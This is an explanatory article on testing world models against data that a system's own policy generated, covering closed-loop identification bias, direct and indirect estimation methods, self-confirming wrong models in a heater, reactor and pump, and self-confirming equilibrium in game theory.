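# Testing a World Model on Data Generated by the System's Own Actions

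## What does it mean to test a world model on data the system produced itself?

A world model predicts the next state of an environment, or the probabilities of its possible next states, from the current state and a system's action. Robots, driving software, factory controllers and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking one. A world model may be a few physical equations or a large neural network, and either kind can be wrong. A natural way to check one is to compare its predictions with what then happens.

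Testing a world model becomes harder once the system is acting, because the system's actions help determine which states come next. The records therefore contain only situations that its own choices helped bring about. A test on these records can still be valuable, but what it establishes depends on how the system chose its actions.

### Terms

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. Control engineers usually call it a "controller". Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) treat the two words as synonyms in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. In their usage, a feedback controller, or policy, maps the current state or measurement to the next input, sometimes also using a reference signal such as a target temperature.

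The transition mechanism, P(s'|s,a), is the true probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a. A world model is an estimate of this mechanism, which nobody observes directly. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing the policy from the world model even when one neural network contains both. They do so because unsafe behaviour can come from a wrong prediction, a wrong objective, or a planner that chose badly among correct predictions, and each needs a different repair.

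Open-loop data are recorded while someone sets the inputs independently of the observations. An engineer who switches a heater on and off by coin toss and logs the temperature collects open-loop data. Closed-loop data are recorded while the inputs depend on what the system observes, as when a thermostat controls the heater. Engineers often have only closed-loop data. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives three reasons: some systems are unstable without control, some have feedback that can't be switched off without damage, and (most commonly) the logs come from normal operation. Heating systems, water works and production plants record data around the clock, and switching off their controllers to run an experiment would be expensive.

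### Why a proof needs a tested model

The question matters most where people want to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes AI supply a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier cannot establish whether the proof also holds in the real world.

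*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives a toy example in which a ball is released at height H and is claimed to always stay between the ground and H. The claim is false without further assumptions, because a ball thrown upward from H rises above H. It becomes provable once Platzer assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls it down, and that it rebounds with exactly the speed it had on landing. The proof is valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the ball stays within those bounds if someone throws it.

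Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how a safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps relative to the model, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For an ε of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 37%. Someone has to estimate ε, and for a system already in use, the evidence comes largely from the system's own operation.

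Some engineers keep testing the model after deployment. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots (2016)* notes that every model deviates from the real robot to some extent, and describes a monitor that compares sensor readings and motor commands with the verified model while the robot drives. If a reading doesn't fit the model, the monitor triggers a safe response such as stopping. The monitor therefore tests the world model on data the system produced itself, in the states the robot actually reaches.

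### A room, a heater and a controller

One small system is enough to show most of the difficulties:

x' = a x + b u + e

Here *x* is how many degrees a room is above its target temperature, and *x'* is the same quantity an hour later. The action, which control engineers write as *u*, is the heater's output relative to its usual level. The coefficient *a* is the share of a deviation that remains after an hour, and *b* is how many degrees one extra unit of heat adds. The noise *e* is everything the equation leaves out, such as wind, sunshine or guests. The world model consists of estimates of *a* and *b* and a description of the noise.

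The controller is

u = −k x

where *k*, the gain, sets how strongly the heater responds. Take *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.4, and let the room be 2 degrees too cold, so that *x* = −2. The controller sets *u* to 0.8. An hour later the room would still be 1.8 degrees too cold without the extra heat; the heater adds 0.4, and the room ends up 1.4 degrees too cold, give or take the noise.

The controller sets the heater from the temperature alone, so *x* determines *u*. In every recorded hour when the room was 2 degrees too cold, the heater ran at 0.8, and the log contains no hour at that temperature with the heater at its usual level. Substituting −k x for *u* reduces the equation to x' = (a − b k) x + e, in which *u* no longer appears. From the log, one can learn only that deviations shrink by a factor of 0.7 each hour.

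The noise also affects the heater's output. When a gust of wind lowers the temperature, the controller adds heat, so the logged values of *u* depend partly on past gusts. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation (2023)* points out that in an open-loop experiment, the input comes from outside the system and is uncorrelated with the measurement noise. With feedback, the input becomes correlated with the noise.

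### Three failures

Fitting or testing a world model on data the system produced itself can go wrong in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The fitted model may be biased. Suppose wind blows all afternoon. The room loses heat, the controller turns up the heater, and the log shows high heater output while the room barely warms. An engineer who estimates the heater's strength from that log without accounting for the persistent wind will conclude that the heater is weaker than it is, and a longer log of windy afternoons will only make the engineer more confident in that mistake. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, showed that some methods still give correct estimates under feedback in a number of cases, while certain common ones fail.

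The test may fail to detect an error in the model. If the controller's gain *k* is fixed, the log determines only the combination *a* − *bk*, so a model that overstates *b* by some amount and *a* by *k* times that amount predicts every recorded hour as well as the true model does. Its predictions become wrong only when somebody installs a controller with a different gain.

The engineer may also detect a real shift and attribute it to the wrong cause. If the owner raises *k* from 0.4 to 0.8, deviations shrink each hour to 0.5 of their size instead of 0.7. An engineer who tracks only how fast the room returns to its target may then suspect that somebody has changed the windows, even though *a* and *b* have not changed. The engineer can as easily make the opposite mistake and credit the new setting for a change caused by wall insulation that builders installed the same week.

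The change in the windows would be exogenous, meaning the system did not cause it, while the effect of the new gain is a policy-induced shift. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, illustrate the distinction with hospitals. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whatever software the hospital runs. A triage program can alter which patients arrive and when, without changing the relation between symptoms and illness. A program that predicts readmission can cause a performative shift, in which a prediction alters the outcome it predicts. For example, a high-risk prediction can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

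### False alarms and power

Two probabilities describe how good a test is. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test rejects a correct model, and power is the probability that it rejects a wrong one.

Suppose the hourly noise in the room is normally distributed, independent from hour to hour, and has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. An engineer averages the model's prediction errors over 100 hours and rejects the model if the average is more than 0.04 degrees from zero. The average has a standard deviation of 0.02 degrees, so a correct model fails this test about 5% of the time. A model whose predictions are 0.06 degrees too warm on average fails about 84% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.05 degrees would cut the false-alarm rate to about 1%, but would also cut the chance of rejecting the biased model to 69%. Only more or better data can improve both rates. With 400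 hours and the original threshold, false alarms almost vanish and the test rejects the biased model about 98% of the time.

The model that overstates *a* and *b* together makes the same predictions as the true model under the current controller, so it fails the test about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The test is no better at detecting this error than rejecting one model in twenty at random. No amount of additional data would change that as long as the gain stays at 0.4. A test's power therefore depends on which error the model contains and on how the system chose its actions while the data came in.

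The figures above also depend on assumptions that may not hold in a working system. The engineer fixed the number of hours in advance, but somebody who checks every morning and stops at the first alarm will reject correct models far more often than 5% of the time. Wind that lasts all afternoon breaks the assumption of independence.

### The current policy and other policies

A test on closed-loop records gives evidence about whether a model's predictions agree with the transition mechanism for the states and actions that the current policy produces. Planning also requires agreement for the states and actions that other policies would produce, because a planner compares actions that the system has not yet taken.

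*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models (2026)* describes the difference as one between observing and intervening. A model that predicts outcomes from past records and actions may not correctly predict what happens when somebody sets the action. In the heating log, the hours of full output are mostly cold and windy. Their average outcome therefore poorly predicts what would happen if the owner turned the heater to full on a mild evening, unless the log also records the wind and the engineer accounts for it.

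Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem in *Dual-Frontier* about how far apart the two questions can be. They consider an agent that uses a world model to choose its actions and does worse than it could have. Part of the loss may come from the agent's decision rule, which would have chosen badly even with a perfect model, and part from the model's errors. They construct a family of two-step environments in which the total loss is always the same, but the share due to the decision rule ranges from none to all of it. The agent's records have the same distribution in every one of these environments, however many episodes it plays. In the worst case, therefore, no method of telling from the records whether the rule or the model caused the entire loss can do better than a coin toss.

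In that construction, the world model can be exact for everything the agent encountered, because the environments may differ only in what would have followed actions the agent never took. The theorem is a worst-case result that proves such environments exist, but not how common they are. It also applies only to passive records, and Zhu and colleagues stress that intervention can recover the missing information.

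A model also doesn't have to be accurate everywhere to be useful for choosing between policies. Zhu and colleagues show that a model can get the transitions as wrong as possible and still assign every policy its correct value, but that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions. Asking whether a model holds for other policies is therefore incomplete without saying which policies, and which decision the model must be accurate enough for.

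### Where the problem came up

Several fields encountered this problem separately. By 1976, control engineers had done enough work on closed-loop data to fill a special session at a symposium in Tbilisi. Gustavsson and colleagues presented a survey there that attributed earlier confusion about the subject to the failure of common methods under feedback. They also noted that feedback may be inherent in economic systems, so an investigator cannot remove it. In the same year, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one government policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

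Statisticians encountered this dependence in sequential experiments, where earlier results determine which treatment the next subject receives. More recently, machine learning researchers began studying predictions that alter their own outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak searched for such work from 2019 onwards and found 724 records before removing duplicates, though they note that economists and linguists had explored the idea long before.

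## Why does feedback bias a model fitted to closed-loop data?

On the windy afternoon described above, feedback made the heater look weaker than it is. Control engineers use the term "closed-loop identification" for fitting a model to data recorded under feedback, and "plant" for the system being modelled, here the room with its heater. An example simpler than the hourly room lets us calculate the error exactly.

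### The bias in the simplest case

Suppose the owner logs only daily averages. Let *y* be the day's average deviation from the target temperature, *u* the average heat output relative to its usual level, and *v* the weather's contribution to that day's temperature:

y = b u + v

The controller corrects the heater many times a day. The owner also adds an amount *r* of her own, which she chooses without looking at the thermometer or the weather:

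u = r − k y

Solving the two equations together gives

y = (b r + v) / (1 + b k)

u = (r − k v) / (1 + b k)

The weather appears in the formula for *u*, with a minus sign, because the controller turns the heater down on warm days. An engineer who fits a straight line to *y* against *u* by least squares gets a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *u*. Since *r* and *v* are independent, the slope in a long log approaches

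(b Var(r) − k Var(v)) / (Var(r) + k² Var(v))

Suppose *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. If the owner's additions have nine times the variance of the weather, the estimate of *b* is 0.35. If the variances are equal, the estimate is −0.25, and the fitted model predicts that heating cools the room. If the owner adds nothing, the estimate is −1.

Without the owner's additions, *u* equals −k y every day, so all the points lie on the line y = −u/k. The regression fits that line, which is the controller's rule inverted and contains no information about the plant. With some external variation, the estimate is a weighted average of the true *b* and −1/k, where the weight on −1/k is the share of the heater's variance that comes from the controller's reaction to the weather. At a variance ratio of nine, that share is 10%, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35.

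Engineers often describe a plant by how strongly it responds to oscillations of each frequency. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) gives the same formula for this description, with the plant's and controller's responses at each frequency in place of *b* and *k*. Enqvist's lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, list two more standard methods that work in open loop but fail under feedback: correlation analysis and the usual subspace methods, which build a state model from large matrices of recorded data.

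### When the bias disappears, and what brings it back

The daily log has no delay, since the heater reacts to the same weather that enters that day's average. In the hourly room, x' = a x + b u + e, the controller sets *u* from the current temperature *x*, before the coming hour's noise *e* occurs. If the noise is independent from hour to hour ("white"), neither *x* nor *u* contains any information about it. Least squares is then consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the true *a* and *b* as the log grows, provided the owner's additions vary enough to separate the two.

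Noise that persists ("coloured" noise) brings the bias back. Suppose the engineer already knows from the building's construction that *a* is 0.9 and only needs *b*, while the controller runs at a gain of 0.4 and the owner adds nothing. With white noise, each deviation is on average 0.7 times the previous one, and the engineer correctly computes b = (0.9 − 0.7)/0.4 = 0.5. If half of each hour's noise carries over into the next, as wind might, a regression of each deviation on the previous one gives 0.889 instead, because the wind that cooled the room last hour is still cooling it. The engineer then computes b = (0.9 − 0.889)/0.4, or about 0.03, so the heater seems to have almost no effect.

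The experiment determines which coefficient is biased. If the owner adds an independent random amount every hour and the engineer estimates both coefficients, the estimate of *b* is correct but the estimate of *a* is too high, so the room looks better insulated than it is.

Measurement noise has a similar effect. If the thermometer reads half a degree too warm, the controller cuts the heat unnecessarily, and the same error affects both the recorded temperature and the heater's output. Variables missing from the log can bias the estimate more. If the owner sees a cold front in the forecast and turns up the heater before it arrives, *u* depends on noise that hasn't happened yet, so the delay no longer protects the estimate. Missing variables can also make the noise persistent, as when warm walls release heat for hours.

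### The direct method

Engineers divide the remedies into direct, indirect and joint input-output methods. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) surveys these approaches and analyses them mathematically, and much later work builds on it. *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures* (Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein, 2018) starts from that survey and adds the numerical comparison it lacked.

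The direct method uses only the recorded inputs and outputs and ignores the feedback. Its usual form, the prediction-error method, fits a model of the plant and a model of the noise together, minimizing the one-step-ahead prediction errors. In the windy log, the noise model would capture that half of the wind persists, and the predictor would subtract that predictable part. The rest of the wind is independent of everything recorded so far, including the heater's output, so the source of the bias is gone.

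The engineer doesn't need to know the controller or the external signal. Enqvist requires that the data be informative and that the model be flexible enough to describe both the true plant and the true noise. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an engineer can easily get the plant right and still use too simple a noise model. Enqvist tests this on 10,000 samples from a first-order plant with second-order noise. A model with the correct plant order that treats the noise as white gives a biased estimate, while a model that also has the correct noise order is accurate. An engineer who doesn't know the noise order can first fit a very large model (Enqvist uses 50 coefficients for past outputs and 100 for past inputs) and then reduce it to a small one.

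An expression due to Lennart Ljung, which Enqvist reproduces, gives the size of the bias at each frequency when the noise model is wrong:

|B|² = (λ / Φ) × (Φₑ / Φ) × |H₀ − H|²

Here *B* is the error in the plant's estimated response, λ is the variance of the white noise behind the disturbance, and Φ is the power of the input at that frequency. Φₑ is the part of Φ due to feedback from the noise, *H₀* is the true noise model, and *H* is the fitted one.

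Because the three factors multiply, a single one near zero nearly removes the bias. A correct noise model removes it however strong the feedback is. In open loop the share Φₑ/Φ is zero, so a crude noise model causes no bias there, but the same model can cause bias on closed-loop data. If neither the noise-model error nor the feedback share is small, the remaining option is to make the input large relative to the noise. The formula assumes a delay, which the daily log lacks, but it still gives the right answer there with the last factor set to one. At a variance ratio of nine, the first factor is 0.225 and the second is 0.1. Their product is 0.0225, and its square root is 0.15, exactly the gap between 0.5 and 0.35.

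Removing the bias doesn't make the estimate precise. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, derive the variance of frequency-by-frequency estimates when the noise is small and find that accuracy is poor at the frequencies where the controller works well. A controller that suppresses disturbances at those frequencies also suppresses the engineer's test signal, so little of it reaches the plant.

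### The indirect and joint methods

Both methods start from the external signal *r*, which is independent of the noise even though *u* is not. In the indirect method, the engineer regresses *y* on *r*. In the daily log, this gives an unbiased estimate of *b*/(1 + *bk*), which is 1/3. The engineer then uses the known gain *k* to solve for the plant coefficient *b*, which is (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.5.

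This method requires no noise model, and its first step can use any open-loop technique, but it does require a record of *r* and exact knowledge of the controller. If the engineer believes the gain is 1 when it is really 0.8, the first slope is 0.357 and the final estimate becomes 0.56. Enqvist warns that any departure from the assumed controller carries over into the estimate, including saturation, as when the heater is at full power and cannot follow the command. The estimates also usually have a higher variance than those of the direct method.

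The joint input-output method does not require knowing the controller. The engineer regresses both *y* and *u* on *r*, obtaining slopes of one third and two thirds, and divides the first by the second to get 0.5, which cancels out the controller's gain. Evers and colleagues recommend this procedure, which they call indirect, because engineers often cannot know the controller exactly. In the two-stage variant, the engineer uses the regression of *u* on *r* to compute the part of the heater's output caused by the owner's additions, then regresses the temperature on that part alone. Economists call a variable used like *r* an instrumental variable.

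The estimate becomes enormous when noise brings the denominator close to zero. Abdalmoaty and Smith note that the variance of such ratio estimators may be infinite for any finite log. Taking the geometric average over two or more experiments generally makes the variance finite.

Plants with several controllers raise a further difficulty. Suppose two rooms share a wall and each has its own controller, and the engineer varies only the first heater. Some of the extra heat leaks into the second room, whose controller turns its own heater down, and this slightly cools the first room. Dividing the first room's response by the first heater's response gives the heater's effect including the other controller's reaction, which Evers and colleagues call the "equivalent plant". This model is correct for designing the first controller only as long as the second stays unchanged. To get the effect of each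 heater alone, the engineer has to excite both in independent experiments and invert a matrix of responses at each frequency. In an experiment on two motors with a flexible coupling, Evers and colleagues obtained significantly different models from the two calculations.

### Checking a model fitted in closed loop

In closed loop, comparing models by their prediction errors on the log, the residuals, can favour the wrong model. In the daily log at a variance ratio of nine, with the weather's variance set to 1, the true model (*b* = 0.5) leaves residuals with a variance of 1. The biased model (*b* = 0.35) leaves residuals with a variance of 0.9, because its coefficient also reflects the correlation between the heater's output and the weather. An engineer who picks the model with the smaller errors will pick the biased one, and fresh data from the same loop will also favour it.

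Engineers usually also test whether the residuals are correlated with the input, since a correlation means that the model has missed part of the input's effect. That test can't find a correlation here, because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with *u* by construction. It is more useful to test the residuals against the external signal, the owner's additions. The true model's residuals are just the weather, which is unrelated to the additions, while the biased model's residuals have a correlation of 0.32 with the additions. In a 400-day log, two unrelated series show a correlation beyond ±0.1 only about 5% of the time, so this test would almost certainly reject the biased model.

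If the plant has dynamics, the engineer repeats the test with the external signal from one hour earlier, two hours earlier and so on. Across twenty delays, a correct model will exceed a 5% limit about once on average, so a single small excess means little. When the engineer tests against the recorded input, a correlation between a residual and *later* inputs is a sign of feedback, not evidence against the model.

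A second test uses closed-loop predictions. The engineer connects the model to a copy of the controller, feeds the recorded *r* into this simulated loop, and compares the simulated temperatures with the recorded ones. If the difference is correlated with the simulated temperatures, the model is wrong. In the daily log, this test gives the same correlation of 0.32. When the system has dynamics, the two tests differ because the simulated loop gives most weight to the errors that matter under the controller in use. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) treats the validation of closed-loop models separately from that of open-loop ones. For unstable plants, closed-loop comparison is often the only practical choice, because the open-loop prediction errors of an unstable model may diverge even when the model is accurate (*Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation*).

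Both tests need an external signal. If the owner adds nothing, the fitted line y = −u passes through every point in the daily log and leaves no residuals to test. Some wrong models then can't be ruled out, however much data the same policy generates.

### Neural networks and nonlinear plants

Most of the guarantees above come from theory about linear plants. Two recent papers from one group at EPFL extend the indirect method to neural networks: *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026).

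Meroi and colleagues build their model from a copy of the known controller in a loop with a trainable network, whose architecture guarantees stability whatever its weights. The network learns the response of the whole closed loop to *r*, and the controller's copy turns this into a model of the plant. They prove that every plant the controller stabilises has exactly one representation of this form. They also prove that the controller stabilises every model of this form, provided the controller is itself stable in a certain sense. Ordinary training, by contrast, can produce a model that the controller would fail to stabilise, even though it stabilises the real plant.

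Both papers prove consistency only when the plant and the controller are linear. In that case the noise can have any spectrum, as long as it is independent of *r*, the excitation is rich enough and the network family contains the true response. For nonlinear systems, Meroi and colleagues show that a bias remains, of second order in the size of the noise. The direct method's bias in the daily log is also proportional to the noise variance, but the indirect method's bias comes only from curvature in the plant and controller, so it should be small where both are nearly linear.

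All the experiments in the two papers are simulations. The 2025 paper simulates a robot that a controller steers to a target, recording 40 runs of 100 steps. With weak excitation, the open-loop mean squared error was 17.7 for an ordinary direct fit, 11.5 for a direct fit with the new structure, and 6.7 for the indirect fit. With excitation five times as strong, the errors were 16.2, 3.9 and 2.7. Much of the gain at strong excitation therefore came from the structure, and the choice between direct and indirect mattered less.

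The 2026 paper tests a similar robot with persistent measurement noise of increasing strength. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the trajectory's average scores 0. Both models in the table have the new structure and differ only in how they were fitted.

| Noise level | Direct, open loop | Indirect, open loop | Direct, closed loop | Indirect, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
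| 0.1 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| 0.5 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| 2 | −7.0 | 60.9 | 87.8 | 82.7 |

At the highest noise level, the direct model is worse than a constant guess in open loop but still beats the indirect model in closed loop. Anyone who scored the two models only with the original controller running would therefore choose the direct model, even though it had failed to learn the robot's dynamics. The direct model's simulation errors also had a 0.28 correlation with the actual measurement noise, which Meroi and colleagues take as confirmation that it had fitted noise as part of the dynamics.

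Weak excitation produced a similar gap without any noise. At a low excitation level, the direct model scored −27.6 in open loop and 95.3 in closed loop, while the indirect model scored 64.4 and 96.5. Since there was no noise to correlate with the input, this gap came from a lack of information in the data.

In 10 of 40 training runs on an unstable plant, the ordinary direct method returned a model that the controller could not stabilise. Both direct methods needed special safeguards to train at all, and then converged to stable models, whereas the indirect method reproduced the plant's instability.

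Larger networks didn't make up for a missing variable. When the robot moved over floors with different patches of friction, a model without the friction map scored 42.2 on new floors, and a version with 15 times as many parameters scored between 36.9 and 40.7. A model given the map scored 86.6.

These results depend on exact knowledge of the controller and a recorded external signal, both of which are readily available in simulation. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* applies a variant of the indirect method to a real rotary inverted pendulum, representing the nonlinear plant as a larger linear system. This method also requires a known controller.

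Meroi and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's expected prediction error that holds with 90% probability and needs no held-out data. In their robot example, the bound was informative with four or more trajectories. Strictly, it applies to a model drawn from an ideal distribution that the training procedure only approximates. It also covers only new trajectories recorded with the same controller and kind of excitation.

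## How can a wrong model match everything its own policy lets it see?

A wrong model can match everything in the log if the system's policy never takes the actions for which the model's predictions are wrong. No test on the log will then reject the model, even if the method is unbiased and the log is unlimited.

### One reactor and two models

A chemical reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat and speeds up as it warms. Its temperature follows the same equation as the room's, x' = a x + b u + e, where *u* is now the heat that a jacket around the vessel supplies, relative to its usual level. The true values are *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1.0, so a deviation left alone grows by 40% every hour. The engineer's model has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, and the controller is u = −k x with *k* = 1.

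With this controller, a deviation in the real reactor shrinks each hour to 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 of its size. The model predicts the same factor, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both equations reduce to x' = 0.4x + e, so if the model also describes the noise correctly, no test on the log can detect the model's error, as with the heater at a fixed gain.

At any other gain, the model and the reactor differ. The table gives the factor by which a deviation changes in one hour. The reactor is stable if the factor lies between −1 and 1, and a negative factor means the controller overshoots.

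| Gain *k* | Real reactor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (controller off) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The model predicts that if the engineer switches the controller off, a deviation of one degree will fade to about 0.35 degrees in ten hours. In the real reactor, it would grow to about 29 degrees. A verifier given this model could still prove that switching off the controller is safe.

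The engineer may have arrived at the gain of 1 by optimizing with the wrong model. Suppose the goal is to minimize the long-run average of 3.2x² + u², which penalizes both temperature deviations and jacket use. The standard formula for optimal linear control, applied to the wrong model, gives a gain of exactly 1. The model also predicts that this average will be 5.0 times the noise variance, and that is what the engineer will measure. The best gain for the real reactor is about 1.16, which lowers the average to 4.82 times the noise variance. In normal running, the wrong model therefore raises the average by less than 4%, and the log shows no sign of the error.

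Other wrong models also fit this log, but acting on them would show that they are wrong. For example, a model with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0 fits equally well but implies that the jacket does nothing, so an engineer who believed it would turn the jacket off and discover the error within hours. The model with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5 is self-confirming, because the policy that is optimal under it produces only data that agree with it.

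*Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes the general case for linear systems with quadratic costs. As the parameter estimates converge, the controller's gain settles and exploration stops. After that, the log determines only the combined behavior of the plant and that gain. A model that starts out correct can also become self-confirming if the plant changes. If the reactor had started at 0.9 and 0.5 and drifted to 1.4 and 1.0, the log at a gain of 1 would look the same throughout, so the drift would be a dormant change.

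### Borkar and Varaiya's result

A system that keeps re-estimating its model can also end up with a wrong one. Borkar and Varaiya's *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* (1979) studies a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The system has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true, and a fixed control law for each. At every step it picks the candidate under which the record so far is most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and applies that candidate's control law.

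Borkar and Varaiya showed that the estimate converges to a candidate that, under its own control law, has the same transition probabilities as the truth under that law. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, write the condition as

p∞(s' | s, π∞(s)) = p*(s' | s, π∞(s)) for all s and s'

where *p∞* is the final estimate, *π∞* the final policy and *p\** the true mechanism. The two sides must agree about the action that the policy picks in each state, and may disagree about every other action.

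Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidates make different predictions for every action in every state, because any action the system takes then helps to tell them apart. Mete and colleagues call this condition highly restrictive and point out that it fails even in a multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

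A small example shows how the system gets stuck. A pump is either clear or clogged in any given hour, and a program runs it slow or fast. The program has two candidate models, one of them true, which give these probabilities that the pump will be clear an hour later:

| State now | Speed | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Slow | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clogged | Slow | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clear | Fast | 0.9 | 0.5 |
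| Clogged | Fast | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both models predict that a pump that always runs slow is clear two thirds of the time. For a pump that always runs fast, the true model predicts 87.5% and the wrong model predicts 29%. The program therefore runs the pump fast when its estimate is the true model and slow when its estimate is the wrong one.

Suppose the program starts with the true model and a clear pump. The pump has a 10% chance of clogging in the first hour, but the wrong model gives a 50% chance. If the pump clogs, the record is five times as likely under the wrong model, so the program switches to that model and runs the pump slowly. The two models make identical predictions for slow running, so later hours can't change how they compare, and the program never runs the pump fast again. A clog in the second or third hour has the same effect. In 27% of runs, the program adopts the wrong model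 within three hours and keeps it permanently.

### Why the surviving errors are pessimistic

Both wrong models understate what the system could achieve. The reactor model's lowest possible cost is 5.0, when the true value is 4.82, and the pump model's best uptime is 67%, when the true value is 87.5%. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why this holds in general. The final model correctly predicts the reward of its own policy, and that policy cannot earn more than the truly best one, so the model's estimate of the best achievable reward is never too high. If a model does overestimate that reward, the system follows the model's policy and collects data that contradict the estimate.

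In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker used this observation to design a remedy that adds a bonus to each candidate's fit, proportional to the reward the candidate predicts under its best policy. The bonus's weight, α(t), must shrink to zero so that the data eventually dominate, but slowly enough that t × α(t) grows without limit. Kumar and Becker proved that the estimate then converges to the truth and the policy to an optimal one, in the sense of long-run averages.

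In the pump example, a clog in the first hour puts the true model's log-likelihood ln 5, or about 1.61, below the wrong model's, and that gap stays fixed as long as the pump runs slow. The true model predicts 0.208 more uptime, so its bonus is larger by 0.208 × t × α(t). If α(t) is 1/√t, this difference exceeds the gap after about 60 hours, and the program tries running the pump fast again.

Mete and colleagues apply the idea to neural world models with an extra training loss that pushes predicted transitions towards higher rewards. They added it to DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited practice, the mean score rose from 97% to 153% of human performance. On Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration game, the modified system scored the same as the original. The higher scores are evidence that the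 optimistic system found better policies, but they don't measure how accurate its model is for the actions its policy avoids. The loss also deliberately makes predictions too favourable while its weight is above zero, so a tester should expect some error from it.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists developed the same idea in game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others will play, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play, meaning in the situations that actually arise. If the players repeat the game, they never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, but their beliefs about situations that never arise may be wrong. Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires correct beliefs about those situations too.

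For a system that acts on a world model, the environment takes the place of the other players. The model must be correct for the actions the policy takes, and the policy must be the best one according to the model. The reactor and the pump both meet these conditions.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) also defines a version in which individuals in the same role hold different beliefs, each consistent with what that individual has seen. Similarly, two identical reactors could run at different gains on different wrong models, each matching its own reactor's log. An engineer who pooled the two logs could solve for both coefficients.

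Fudenberg and Levine use laboratory games to argue that such beliefs matter in practice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Responders who reject an offer know how much they are giving up. Proposers who offer too much lose money without knowing it, because they could learn the smallest acceptable offer only by trying lower ones. These unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses.

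### The learner who stops experimenting

A learner that updates its beliefs perfectly may still keep a false one because it judges that testing it isn't worth the expected loss. Fudenberg and Levine study this with a two-armed bandit, where the status quo has a known payoff of 0 and a new option yields +1 or −1 with unknown probabilities. The learner starts with a belief about the new option and updates it by Bayes' rule. It also discounts future payoffs, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now.

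They simulated 10,000 runs for each case and measured learning effectiveness, which is 1 if the learner does as well as someone who knows the truth and 0 if it loses the whole difference between the two options.

| True average payoff of the new option | Payoff the learner expects | Effectiveness, discount factor 0.5 | Effectiveness, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.000 | 0.506 |
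| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | not reported | 0.965 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.475 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | not reported | 0.706 |

In the lower three rows the learner is too optimistic, tries the new option, and gradually learns that it is bad. The Lucas critique concerns mistakes of this kind, where a false belief leads a government to adopt a bad policy and the results then show that the belief was false. In the upper three rows the learner is too pessimistic. An impatient learner never tries the new option, so its effectiveness is exactly zero. A patient learner may try it, but in the second row the learner is initially so pessimistic that even with a discount factor of 0.9 it passes up an option that yields 0.5 on average.

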